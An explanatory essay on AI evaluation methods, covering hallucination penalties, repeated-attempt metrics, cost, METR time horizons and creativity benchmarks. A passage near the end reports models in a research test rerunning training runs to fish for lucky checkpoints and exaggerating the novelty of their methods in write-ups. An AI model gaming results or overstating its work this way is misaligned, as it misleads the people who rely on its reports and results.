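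Suppose a model's best answer has probability p of being right. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer or an abstention earns zero, answering has an expected score of p, which is higher than the score for abstaining whenever p is above zero. Even a random guess at a stranger's birthday, which will be right about once in 365 tries, has a higher expected score than abstaining.

The tester can change this by subtracting L points for a wrong answer. Answering now pays only if

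p − (1 − p)L > 0, which means p > L / (1 + L).

To make a model answer only when its confidence exceeds a threshold t, the tester sets the penalty for a wrong answer, L, to t / (1 − t). A threshold of 50% requires a penalty of one point, 75% requires three points and 90% requires nine. Indian engineering entrance exams and earlier versions of the American SAT also took off marks for wrong answers.

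Suppose two models take a test with 100 questions. Model A gets 60 right and abstains on 40, while Model B gets 65 right and 35 wrong. B has the higher accuracy, 65% to 60%. If both know the same 60 answers, B guessed on the other 40 and got five right. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses one, A scores 60 and B scores 65 − 35 = 30. The two would tie if a wrong answer lost one seventh of a point. Anyone who thinks a wrong answer does more than a seventh as much harm as a right answer does good should therefore prefer A, and that probably includes most people who ask factual questions.

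Real models show the same pattern. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), an article about the paper, compares two of the company's small models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions:

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |

The older o4-mini is slightly ahead on accuracy. But when gpt-5-thinking-mini answers, it is right 46% of the time, against 24% for o4-mini. With a penalty of one point per error, gpt-5-thinking-mini would score −4 and o4-mini −51. A program that replied "I don't know" to everything would score zero, higher than both.

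Kalai and colleagues go further and argue that scoring by accuracy helps hallucinations persist. Developers choose data, training methods and finished models partly by their benchmark scores, so a change that makes a model more cautious looks like a step backwards. This causal claim is harder to establish than the arithmetic. They also trace hallucinations to the first stage of training, when a model learns to imitate text and tends to make up facts that rarely appear in it. By their analysis, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage.

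### Telling the model what an error costs

AI testers have long used penalties for errors too, but they have usually applied them afterwards without telling the model. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later *Nature* article by the same team, proposes "open-rubric" tests, in which each question includes the scoring rules for right answers, errors and abstentions. If a prompt offers 75% of a point for abstaining, for example, the model should answer only if it is more than 75% sure. This creates the same incentive as a three-point penalty and may be easier to understand. The team would convert existing benchmarks to this format, because separate hallucination tests have little influence when hundreds of other tests reward guessing.

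To see what difference this makes, they ran four models on the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA, first as usual and then with a simple check. In the check, the model wrote two separate answers, judged whether they were consistent, and abstained if they weren't. The first number in each cell of this table is the result without the check, and the second is with it. The net score subtracts one point for each error.

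| Model | Accuracy, rule not stated | Net score, rule not stated | Accuracy, rule stated | Net score, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

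The check lowers every model's ordinary accuracy, so a developer who looked only at that number would discard it. When the rule is stated, the check raises every model's score in both columns. This comparison slightly favors the check, because when the rule was never to abstain, the researchers replaced it with a different check that picked the better of the two answers. The gain in the third column therefore comes from a second try, not from caution.

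More striking, I think one can fairly say, is what happened to Claude Opus 4.5 without any check.

Telling Claude to make its best guess raised its accuracy from 0.37 to 0.46, which cut its distance from GPT-5 from twelve points to four. Most of the original gap came from Claude being less willing to guess. With no rule stated, Claude was already slightly ahead of GPT-5 and Grok 4 on the net score, though it trailed both on accuracy. Kalai and colleagues report a similar reversal between the two small OpenAI models, where the cautious model also becomes the more accurate one once the questions state the rule.

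Stating the rule did not make the models good at predicting whether their answers would be correct. Without the check, all four had negative scores with penalties of three and nine points, so they would have scored higher by never answering.

The proposal has some weaknesses, and its authors concede several. Chatbot users rarely say how sure they want an answer to be. A model could learn to be careful only when a prompt mentions penalties and keep guessing confidently everywhere else, so a good open-rubric score is only indirect evidence about ordinary use. A test that leaves the rule unstated is closer to real life, but its makers have to decide how bad each error is, since inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than overstating how many people a lift can carry.

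Sorting responses into right, wrong and abstained is also coarse. "Sometime in autumn" is a useful answer to a question about a birthday, but it fits none of the three well. In some work, such as writing code, a failed attempt can also be useful. Artificial Analysis (2025) makes this point, but holds that a model should never make up facts. These objections count against using the same penalty for wrong answers everywhere, so they do little to defend the present practice of setting it at zero everywhere.

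### What a "hallucination rate" divides by what

AA-Omniscience, the benchmark with the question about coal coke, is a prominent attempt to score abstention differently. Its first version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics, from law to software. The model gets no tools, and the prompt tells it that abstaining is better than giving a wrong answer, though not by how much. Another model sorts the replies into correct (c), partially correct (p), incorrect (i) and not attempted (a). Jackson and colleagues then calculate three numbers:

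- Accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)
- Hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)
- Omniscience Index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

The hallucination rate is therefore the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get fully right. This differs from both the share of all questions the model got wrong and the share of its answers that were wrong.

In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported hallucination rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. Only Claude Fable 5.2 had higher accuracy than Astra on the same test, though a reader could easily take the 59% to mean that Astra makes up more than half of what it says.

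Fable's results look very different depending on the measure. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the page for the current version, lists it first in both accuracy, at 79%, and net score (the new name for the index), at 67. The difference between the two is the share of all questions it got wrong, about 12%. It failed to get 21% fully right, so its hallucination rate, which is the wrong answers as a share of that 21%, must be around 12/21, or 57%, give or take several points for rounding.

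The denominator of the hallucination rate shrinks as a model answers more questions correctly, and the questions left in it are presumably the hardest. The rate is therefore awkward for comparing models with different amounts of knowledge. In the 2025 results, Claude 4.5 Haiku had a hallucination rate of only 26%, but it answered just 16% of the questions correctly, so it got about 22% of all questions wrong. That is nearly twice Fable's share, even though the 2025 questions were easier, since the new version leaves out those that had become too easy. A model that never answered would have a rate of zero. The lowest rates on the current list are 4%, for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort. The third lowest, 8%, is for a small model, LFM3-1.7B.

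Hallucination is also defined in other ways. OpenAI's article on SimpleQA uses "rate of hallucination" for wrong answers as a share of all questions, which gives 75% for o4-mini and 26% for gpt-5-thinking-mini. Artificial Analysis' formula would give 99% and 33% for the same replies. Neither formula distinguishes guesses from other wrong answers, so a model that has learned a popular misconception and repeats it with full confidence is counted the same as one that invents a date.

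One weakness of the index is that a model that always abstained would score 0, which Jackson and colleagues note would have put it fourth among the 36 models they first tested. But the index separates wrong answers from abstentions, which accuracy does not. GPT-5 at high effort tied for the highest accuracy in that group, 39%, but had a hallucination rate of 81%. Its index works out to about −10, below the roughly −6 of Haiku, which had 16% accuracy. Whether that order is right depends on whether a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good. The low hallucination rates of the two Gemini models suggest that developers can build models that abstain even though most leaderboards reward guessing, the incentive that Kalai and colleagues describe.

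### One success in several attempts, or success every time

A model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so testers also have to decide how to count repeated attempts. One common measure, pass@k, gives credit for a task if at least one of k attempts succeeds. A stricter one, often written pass^k, gives credit only if all k succeed. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of getting credit is 1 − (1 − p)^k under pass@k and p^k under pass^k.

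Two models with the same average can look completely different. Suppose the Steady model always solves the same 70 tasks out of 100 and never the other 30, while the Erratic model has a 70% chance on every task:

| | One attempt | At least one of five | All five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Erratic | 70% | 99.8% | 16.8% |

Real models fall somewhere in between. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) reported that Codex, an early programming model, solved 28.8% of a set of problems when it had one attempt at each, and 70.2% when it had 100 attempts and only one had to succeed. If Codex had had a 28.8% chance of solving every problem on each attempt, it would have solved practically all of them within 100 attempts. It evidently had very little chance of solving some of the problems, however often it tried.

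Yao, Shinn and colleagues introduced the stricter measure in *τ-bench* (2024), which tests agents on simulated customer service. GPT-4o, then one of the best models, completed about 60% of the retail tasks on a single attempt, but fewer than 25% in all eight attempts. If every attempt at every task had an independent 60% chance of success, the model would have completed less than 2% of the tasks all eight times, so it must have handled some tasks reliably.

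Counting the best of several attempts makes sense when something can pick out the successful one, such as a program that runs the code or checks the proof. Without such a check, a user given five answers can't tell which is correct. The measure also inflates the scores of models that guess, because a model that picks at random among four options will hit the right one at least once in five attempts 76% of the time. For an agent that issues refunds or changes bookings, each failed attempt may already have caused harm, so the share of tasks it completes every time is more relevant. Neither measure includes the cost of running the extra attempts.

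## Speed, cost and the length of the task

A model can score higher if it gets more attempts, reasons for longer before it answers, or runs as several copies working on a task in parallel. Codex's score more than doubled when it had 100 attempts at each problem, so the score means little without the number of attempts. Each score applies only to a particular budget, and a full description of performance is a curve showing the score at each level of time, tokens or money. The effort settings in the AA-Omniscience results, such as "medium" and "maximum", are points on such curves.

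The budget can also be a person's time. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot study by a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, people had eight hours to speed up a program that gives a model further training. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. The group using Fable took about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the Opus group reached in eight. If the program could hardly have been sped up beyond that level, the two groups' final results would have been almost the same, and comparing only those results would have missed the roughly 3.6 hours that Fable saved.

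### Delay, throughput and time to finish

A model can be fast in several ways. Response delay is the time from sending a prompt to receiving the first words of the answer, and total time is how long it takes to receive the complete answer. Throughput is the amount of work done per unit of time, such as tokens per second or tasks per hour.

Suppose one model writes 100 tokens a second but reasons for 20,000 tokens on each task, while another writes 50 tokens a second and needs only 1,000. The first has twice the throughput in tokens, yet it takes 200 seconds to finish and the second takes 20. Running 100 copies of the first model multiplies its throughput by 100, but each task still takes 200 seconds. A company that sorts a million old invoices overnight can live with that, while a caller waiting for a voice assistant can't. (MLPerf, a family of industry benchmarks for AI hardware and software,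 tests delay and throughput under separate conditions.)

### Cost per solved task

Suppose model A solves 80% of tasks at $4 an attempt, and model B solves 60% at $0.50. On 100 tasks, A costs $400 and solves 80, which is $5 for each one solved. B costs $50 and solves 60, or about $0.83 per solved task.

B is the better choice for a buyer who can easily recognize failures, such as a programmer whose code has to pass automatic tests. If B's attempts are independent, a second try at the 40 failures costs another $20 and solves about 24 of them. B has then solved 84 tasks for $70, which is more than A solves for $400. If B always fails on the same 40 tasks, a second try doesn't help, but the programmer can pass those 40 to A for $160. If A can solve everything B can, it will solve 20 of them, bringing the total to 80 tasks for $210, about half the price of using A for everything.

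Checking a model's work often costs more than running the model. If an accountant spends $10 worth of time checking each attempt, A costs $14 / 0.8 = $17.50 per solved task and B costs $10.50 / 0.6 = $17.50, so B is no longer cheaper. If checking costs more than that, A is cheaper.

If nobody checks the results, the buyer has to count the harm done by wrong ones. If each wrong result costs F dollars, the average cost per task is 4 + 0.2F for A and 0.5 + 0.4F for B, so A is cheaper once F exceeds $17.50. Someone who wants film recommendations should choose B. A law firm that files whatever the model writes should choose A, though it would be better to start checking the output.

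A tester who publishes results doesn't know what a failure costs each reader, but can still rule out some systems for everyone. One system dominates another if it solves at least as many tasks for no more money, and does better on at least one of the two. Here are A and B with three more imaginary systems:

| System | Tasks solved | Cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| B | 60% | $0.50 |
| C | 55% | $1.00 |
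| D | 70% | $3.00 |
| A | 80% | $4.00 |
| E | 78% | $6.00 |

B dominates C, and A dominates E. The undominated systems, B, D and A, form the frontier, and which of them is best depends on the buyer. A leaderboard sorted by score alone would rank E second, although nobody who cares only about score and cost should buy it. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of AI agents, shows cost beside accuracy for this reason.

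Even D, which is on the frontier, costs more than a combination of A and B that performs equally well. A buyer who randomly sends half the tasks to A and half to B will solve 70% of them, the same as with D, for a lower average cost of $2.25.

### How METR measures a time horizon

A system's cost and speed don't show how big its tasks are. METR measures a task's size by the time a skilled person needs for it. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. The two hours in a two-hour horizon are the skilled person's working time, not the model's. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

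The method comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). It uses tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that take people from one second to more than 20 hours. METR hires professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, and generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken by the people who complete it successfully, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. When METR has no reliable times for a task, it usually uses an expert's estimate.

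The model then attempts each task several times, within a limit on tokens and time, and each attempt passes or fails. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which gives the model's probability of success on a task of length t:

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

The fitting program chooses h and β separately for each model. When t equals h, the fraction is 1/2, so h is the 50% horizon. The other number, β, sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting p to 0.8 and solving for t gives the 80% horizon:

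80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

The 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon when β = 1 and about a tenth when β = 0.6. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists METR's figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. These correspond to a β of about 0.8.

The curve averages over very different tasks. Of those that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 solved about a third on every attempt, another third on no attempt, and the rest on some attempts. So a user with a particular two-hour task shouldn't assume that GPT-5 has an even chance of solving it, or that trying again will help.

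### Why the two horizons are so far apart

Part of the gap between the 80% and 50% horizons comes from METR's choice of a logistic curve, although the 80% horizon would be shorter under any sensible curve. The logistic curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, but real models occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial. Fitting these failures flattens the whole curve, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% horizon.

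METR (2026) showed how large this effect is with data from Claude Opus 4.6. When METR's analyst changed every failure on a task under 15 minutes into a success, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. For recent models, fitting several other reasonable curves lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%.

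### The latest values

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, March 2026) put Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the 12 hours literally. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that its existing tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

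Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), which METR published in November, gives results from a set with longer tasks. Faisal's news article *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), which draws on other outlets' coverage, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives the earlier pace as one doubling every seven months since 2019, possibly speeding up to every four months in 2024.

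The interval for Opus 4.6, a much older model, includes a 40-hour working week. The long-term trend across many models is therefore better evidence of progress than a comparison between any two.

### Objections to the time horizon

Many objections concern the choice of tasks. METR's tasks are self-contained and have answers that a program can check, while most work depends on earlier conversations and has no clear pass mark. METR agrees that a horizon applies only to the kind of task it was measured on. In other fields, it found similar trends but very different horizons, which were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve using a computer by looking at the screen. It also found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result than when automatic checks were used.

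*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts based on METR's chart with data that OpenAI and Google published about their own internal work. At 80% success, the forecast horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Faisal puts the internal horizons at only about 16 and nine minutes, respectively. Naam, an author and investor, estimates METR's values from the Epoch Capabilities Index instead of using the measured ones. The gap is also hard to interpret because even a perfect model would have no 80% horizon if more than a fifth of the tasks that employees gave it were impossible or badly described. Still, a large gap is consistent with METR's own results on messy work, and it is a good reason not to apply the chart to a whole job.

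Another objection is that too few of the tasks are long. *How to game the METR plot* criticizes people for drawing large conclusions about AI progress from 14 samples. Its example is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a horizon of 59 minutes even though it solved almost 60% of the tasks between one and two hours long. The model solved nothing between two and four hours, and those failures pulled the curve down. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228 and more than doubled the number that take eight hours or longer, to 31, but conceded that it still had too few hard ones. A few tasks can still change a model's horizon by hours. When METR left out the publicly available tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because the model had done very well on a few of the machine-learning problems removed.

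Writing longer tasks may not fully solve this. METR doesn't count 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a 1,000-hour task, because 1,000 people could each take one. Cotra suspects that many projects lasting months are similarly made up of tasks that take a few weeks each. If so, a model that reliably handles a few weeks' work might handle much larger projects, and a horizon of a year would add little. Cotra thinks splitting up projects this way probably won't fully work, since dividing a six-month project cleanly could itself take two months.

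The human times are also open to question. The people METR hires have never seen the project before, so they are slower than someone who works on it every day. METR acknowledges this and suggests thinking of a two-hour task as two hours for a new hire or a freelancer. The times are noisy too. METR estimates that 80% of single attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of the experts' guesses within a factor of four. The tasks that look longest are likely to be those whose length somebody overestimated, which inflates the horizons of the best models. Correcting for this might lower those horizons by about 30%, but METR can't rule out a reduction of anywhere from zero to 60%. Faisal reports that most of the human times in the November set are estimates, so the problem has probably grown.

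Other errors have the opposite effect and make the horizons too short. METR averages only the successful people's times, so a task that one person solved in two hours and three people gave up on counts as a two-hour task. When ErnestScribbler (2026) accounted for failed attempts in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the horizons rose by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of this analysis. That makes sense, because an error that changes every task's estimated time by the same factor changes all the horizons equally and doesn't affect the trend. The trend would be wrong if the error grew with the length of the task, for example if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

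Doubling a system's time horizon does not mean doubling its ability, even if the horizon is measured perfectly. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a human needs. Among tasks that take humans between two and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for the systems. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues more broadly that no existing measure of AI capability has units of equal size. This undermines claims that AI is getting better "exponentially", but not statements like "this model can do most four-hour tasks of this kind".

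### Is speed part of ability?

A time horizon leaves out how long the model itself takes, and for many purposes it should. A mathematician who needs a proof gets the same proof whether the model finds it in a second or a week. But an interpreter who takes a week is no use in a conversation, and we wouldn't say that a system can drive if it notices a child on the road ten seconds too late. Meeting the deadline is part of such tasks, so a system that is too slow can't do them.

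Time can't be left out completely, even in mathematics. A very simple program could list every possible string of symbols, check whether each one is a valid proof, and eventually find a proof of any theorem that has one. For most interesting theorems, it would run for far longer than the age of the universe. With no time limit, this program would count as a perfect theorem prover, so when people say a system can prove theorems, they must mean within some time limit, even if they don't state it.

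Below that limit, speed matters mainly because it leaves a system time for more attempts. A model that takes a second per attempt can make about 600,000 attempts in a week. If a program can check the answers, the model may well solve problems in that week that it would almost never solve in a single attempt.

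## Creativity and other work with no answer key

A program can check whether a proof is valid, but not whether a poem, a joke, a business plan or the choice of a research question is good. A benchmark for such work has no answer key, so its makers need some other rule for deciding what counts as success.

Psychologists who study creativity have worked on this problem for decades. In *Taking the U.S. Patent Office Criteria Seriously*, the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton complains that the field has paid too little attention to what creativity means. The most common definition requires that a creative idea be novel and that it be useful or valuable.

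Novelty and value are both hard to measure. Judging novelty means comparing a work with everything that already exists, and nobody can search all of that, especially what was never published. Value depends on who judges and when. Gregor Mendel published his experiments on peas in 1866, and biologists mostly ignored them until 1900.

### A random string, a pastiche and a rediscovery

Averaging scores for novelty and value can give credit to worthless work. A random string of 200 letters is almost certainly new but has no value, so if each quality is scored from 0 to 1, the string averages 0.5. Kim and Runco propose a weighted geometric mean instead in *Quantifying the Standard Definition of Creativity*. With equal weights, this is the square root of the product of the two scores, so the string gets √(1 × 0) = 0.

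A competent imitation of a Sherlock Holmes story has the opposite problem. Readers may love it, but it contains little that is new. If it scores 0.1 for novelty and 0.9 for value, its average is also 0.5, but its geometric mean is 0.3. The formula works here only if the judge knows the original stories, because someone who has never read one might give the imitation 0.8 for novelty.

Suppose a schoolgirl who has never seen a proof of Pythagoras' theorem finds one herself. Her proof isn't new to the world, as a patent would require, but it still shows ability because it is new to her. To judge her ability this way, a teacher has to know that she hadn't seen the proof before. Outsiders can rarely establish this for a language model, because developers mostly keep the training text secret.

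### Tests of divergent thinking

Psychologists often test divergent thinking, the component of creativity that involves coming up with many different ideas in response to an open question. In the Alternative Uses Task, people list uses for an everyday object such as a brick. *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity* (Zhuo, Tong and colleagues, 2026) gives building a house as a typical answer and a paperweight as a more creative one. Human raters usually have to score the answers, which is slow and subjective.

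The Divergent Association Task avoids raters. People list ten nouns that are as different from each other as possible, and a program looks up each word in a table that represents it as a list of numbers, calculated from the words that tend to appear near it. Words that people use in similar contexts have a cosine similarity close to 1. The score is

100 × (1 − average similarity of the 45 pairs),

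so an average similarity of 0.2 gives a score of 80. "Shoes" and "soccer" are closer together than "rosemary" and "prickle", and therefore earn less.

Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues (2026), in *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models*, compared models with 100,000 people on this task. GPT-4 scored significantly higher than the average person, and Gemini Pro scored about the same. When the researchers raised GPT-4's temperature, a setting that makes its choice of words more random, its average rose to 85.6, higher than 72% of the human scores. But no model in a longer list, which included releases up to June 2025, matched the average of the higher-scoring half of the people. Both results can hold because the average of the upper half of a bell curve lies at about the 79th percentile, so a model can outscore 72% of people and still fall below that average.

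The human average also varies between studies. It was 80.86 among the 26,585 people in Zhuo and colleagues' data, and 76.95 in the smaller sample of *The current state of artificial intelligence generative language models is more creative than humans on divergent thinking tasks*. A model that scored 79 would count as less creative than the average person in the first study and more creative than the average person in the second.

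A more serious problem is that the task measures only distance between words, which has to do with novelty and not with value. A program that picked ten nouns at random from a large dictionary would probably do well, for the same reason that a random string is novel. The task is still useful for people because their scores correlate with their results on other creativity tests. Nobody can assume that the same correlations hold for models. GPT-4 beat the average person on the word lists, yet when Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues applied a similar measure to haikus and film synopses, the human-written ones scored higher. (The people who wrote the synopses were probably not average, so this is only a hint.)

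GPT-4's lists were also alike. "Microscope" appeared in 70% of them and "elephant" in 60%, while the most common word in the human lists, "car", appeared in 1.4%. A later version, GPT-4-turbo, put "ocean" in more than 90% of its lists. Each list could still score well because the program compares words only within a list.

### Good answers that are all alike

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) looked for this kind of sameness in chatbots' answers to ordinary requests. They had each model answer 100 open-ended requests 50 times each, and used a program to measure how similar the answers were. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. When they asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, two Qwen models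 both wrote "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

A similarity of 0.8 is hard to interpret without a baseline. Answers to unrelated requests score between 0.1 and 0.2, but Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that this baseline is too low, because any two sensible answers to the same request share a topic and usually a format. When the team compared answers that expressed different ideas, such as "time is a river" and "time is a thief", the typical similarity was about 0.7, and between 20% and 32% of the pairs exceeded 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the sameness remains after a fairer comparison.

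Counting ideas is easier to understand than measuring distances. Schaeffer and colleagues had 15 models write 750 metaphors about time, and another model noted what each one compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of them. People have been comparing time to a river since antiquity, so this may partly reflect what the models learned from us. Finding out would require collecting metaphors from people. Schaeffer and colleagues tried this on a small scale, but they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

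The human comparison for the lists of nouns is between one model answering 500 times and thousands of people answering once each. That is the right comparison if the concern is what happens to a culture when millions of people consult the same model. It doesn't show that the model is less creative than a single person, who might also produce very similar lists if she took the test 500 times and forgot each attempt.

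Scoring answers one at a time can't detect a lack of variety. Suppose 100 people each ask a model for a metaphor about time, and each rates the result 8 out of 10. The average is 8 whether the model wrote 100 different metaphors or the same one 100 times. If 80.5% of the answers contain a river, two answers chosen at random will both contain one about 65% of the time. If the ratings differed, replacing every answer with the highest-rated one would raise the average. A tester who cares about variety therefore has to score the whole set, for instance by measuring the share of answers that use the most common idea. The tester also has to score quality, because random strings would be varied but useless.

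Part of the sameness comes from the prompt. When Schaeffer and colleagues told the models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, or to avoid what most language models would write, the most common idea's share of classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35%. But the number of distinct ideas didn't rise significantly.

### Experts, voters and AI judges

Even with a good definition, someone has to judge the work, and experts often disagree. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment, run in 2014 and again in 2021, in which two separate committees at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, reviewed the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a rerun.

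The two figures are consistent, although the second sounds much worse. Suppose the committees each accept 250 of the same 1,000 papers. If they agree on 125 acceptances, each also accepts 125 papers that the other rejects, so they disagree on 250 papers, a quarter of the total. Two committees choosing at random would agree on about 62 acceptances and disagree on about 375 papers. The reviewers therefore did better than chance, but a single acceptance is weak evidence that a paper is good.

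Votes from users are much cheaper. On LMArena, which used to be called Chatbot Arena, voters don't know which models wrote the two answers they are comparing. A program then gives each model a rating that makes the observed votes as probable as possible. On the scale the site uses, a model with a lead of d points should win a share of

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

of the votes between the two. The Aggregate Digest, a newsletter, listed the model Muse Spark 1.1 at 1490 points, sixth out of 374. It should win 64% of votes against a model with 1390 points, but only 51.4% against one with 1480. Several places on the leaderboard can therefore separate models whose answers most users would find about equally good.

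The formula doesn't account for why people vote as they do. Suppose that when two answers are equally good, voters choose the longer one 60% of the time. A model that always writes the longer answer then gains about 70 points without being any better. One remedy is to add the difference in length to the formula and estimate its effect along with the ratings. When Chatbot Arena's researchers did this in 2024, they found that length influenced votes far more than headings, lists or bold type. The adjustment isn't perfect, because some long answers are better for being long. Users also can't easily tell whether a confident answer is true. In addition, developers can try out several versions of a model privately and publish only the best result.

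The cheapest grader is another language model. An AI judge can mark thousands of stories overnight, but it works best when people would agree on the mark. Jiang and colleagues collected 31,250 human judgments of answers to open-ended requests, with 25 people judging each item. AI judges matched the human ratings less well when people disagreed with one another, even if the answers were of similar quality overall. If 25 people split 13 to 12 over two mottos, there is no correct verdict. The AI judge's score then reflects one taste among several, and a developer who trains models to score well with that judge will probably get more of the sameness that Jiang and colleagues describe.

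### Discovery as a test

Judging a discovery seems to avoid some of these problems, because a new method either works or it doesn't. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked two models to invent a better way to further train a language model. The standard was SDPO, a method recently invented by humans in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialized chips and no internet access.

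OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but its method made training much slower, and with equal training time it achieved only 15%. Claude Fable 5's method failed to improve performance. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better result, and Fable described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Both models' write-ups also exaggerated how new the methods were. A judge who saw only the write-ups would have overrated the models, so the researchers had to check everything themselves.

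The standard was harsh, because SDPO is a success picked from the many things human researchers try, most of which presumably fail. We don't know how often a human team with the same budget would match SDPO.

Kirgis and colleagues tested a larger part of a researcher's job. They took the central questions of two unpublished conference papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 for the use of the model. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers rejected both of their papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The papers scored 3 and 2 out of 4 for originality, which was at least as high as any other mark for the same paper. The worst problems concerned the value of the work. The agents tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and drew conclusions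 that the evidence didn't support. When flaws came up in reviews, the agents mostly added caveats instead of changing their approach.

The reviewers may have been stricter because they knew that an AI had written the papers and because they had already answered the same questions in their own way. Two papers are also a very small sample. A second run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol and a different scaffold, failed in nearly all the same ways, so the scaffold probably wasn't the main cause of the failures. AI reviewers also rejected every draft and found many of the flaws that the human reviewers later raised. This is encouraging for AI judges, though a judge that rejects everything would have made the same decisions.

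Newer models have come out since then and may do better. But *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those two models and four others on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

AI's record in mathematics looks completely different. In 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, that he had found with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, as they report in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

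Before this proof was found, mathematicians had agreed for more than a century that one would be extremely valuable, and they knew from searching that none existed. For a famous open problem like this, the novelty and value of a proof, the two parts of the definition of creativity, are settled in advance, and only correctness has to be checked. In most research, somebody first has to decide which question is worth asking, and neither the proof nor the computer that checked it is evidence of how well a model would do that.

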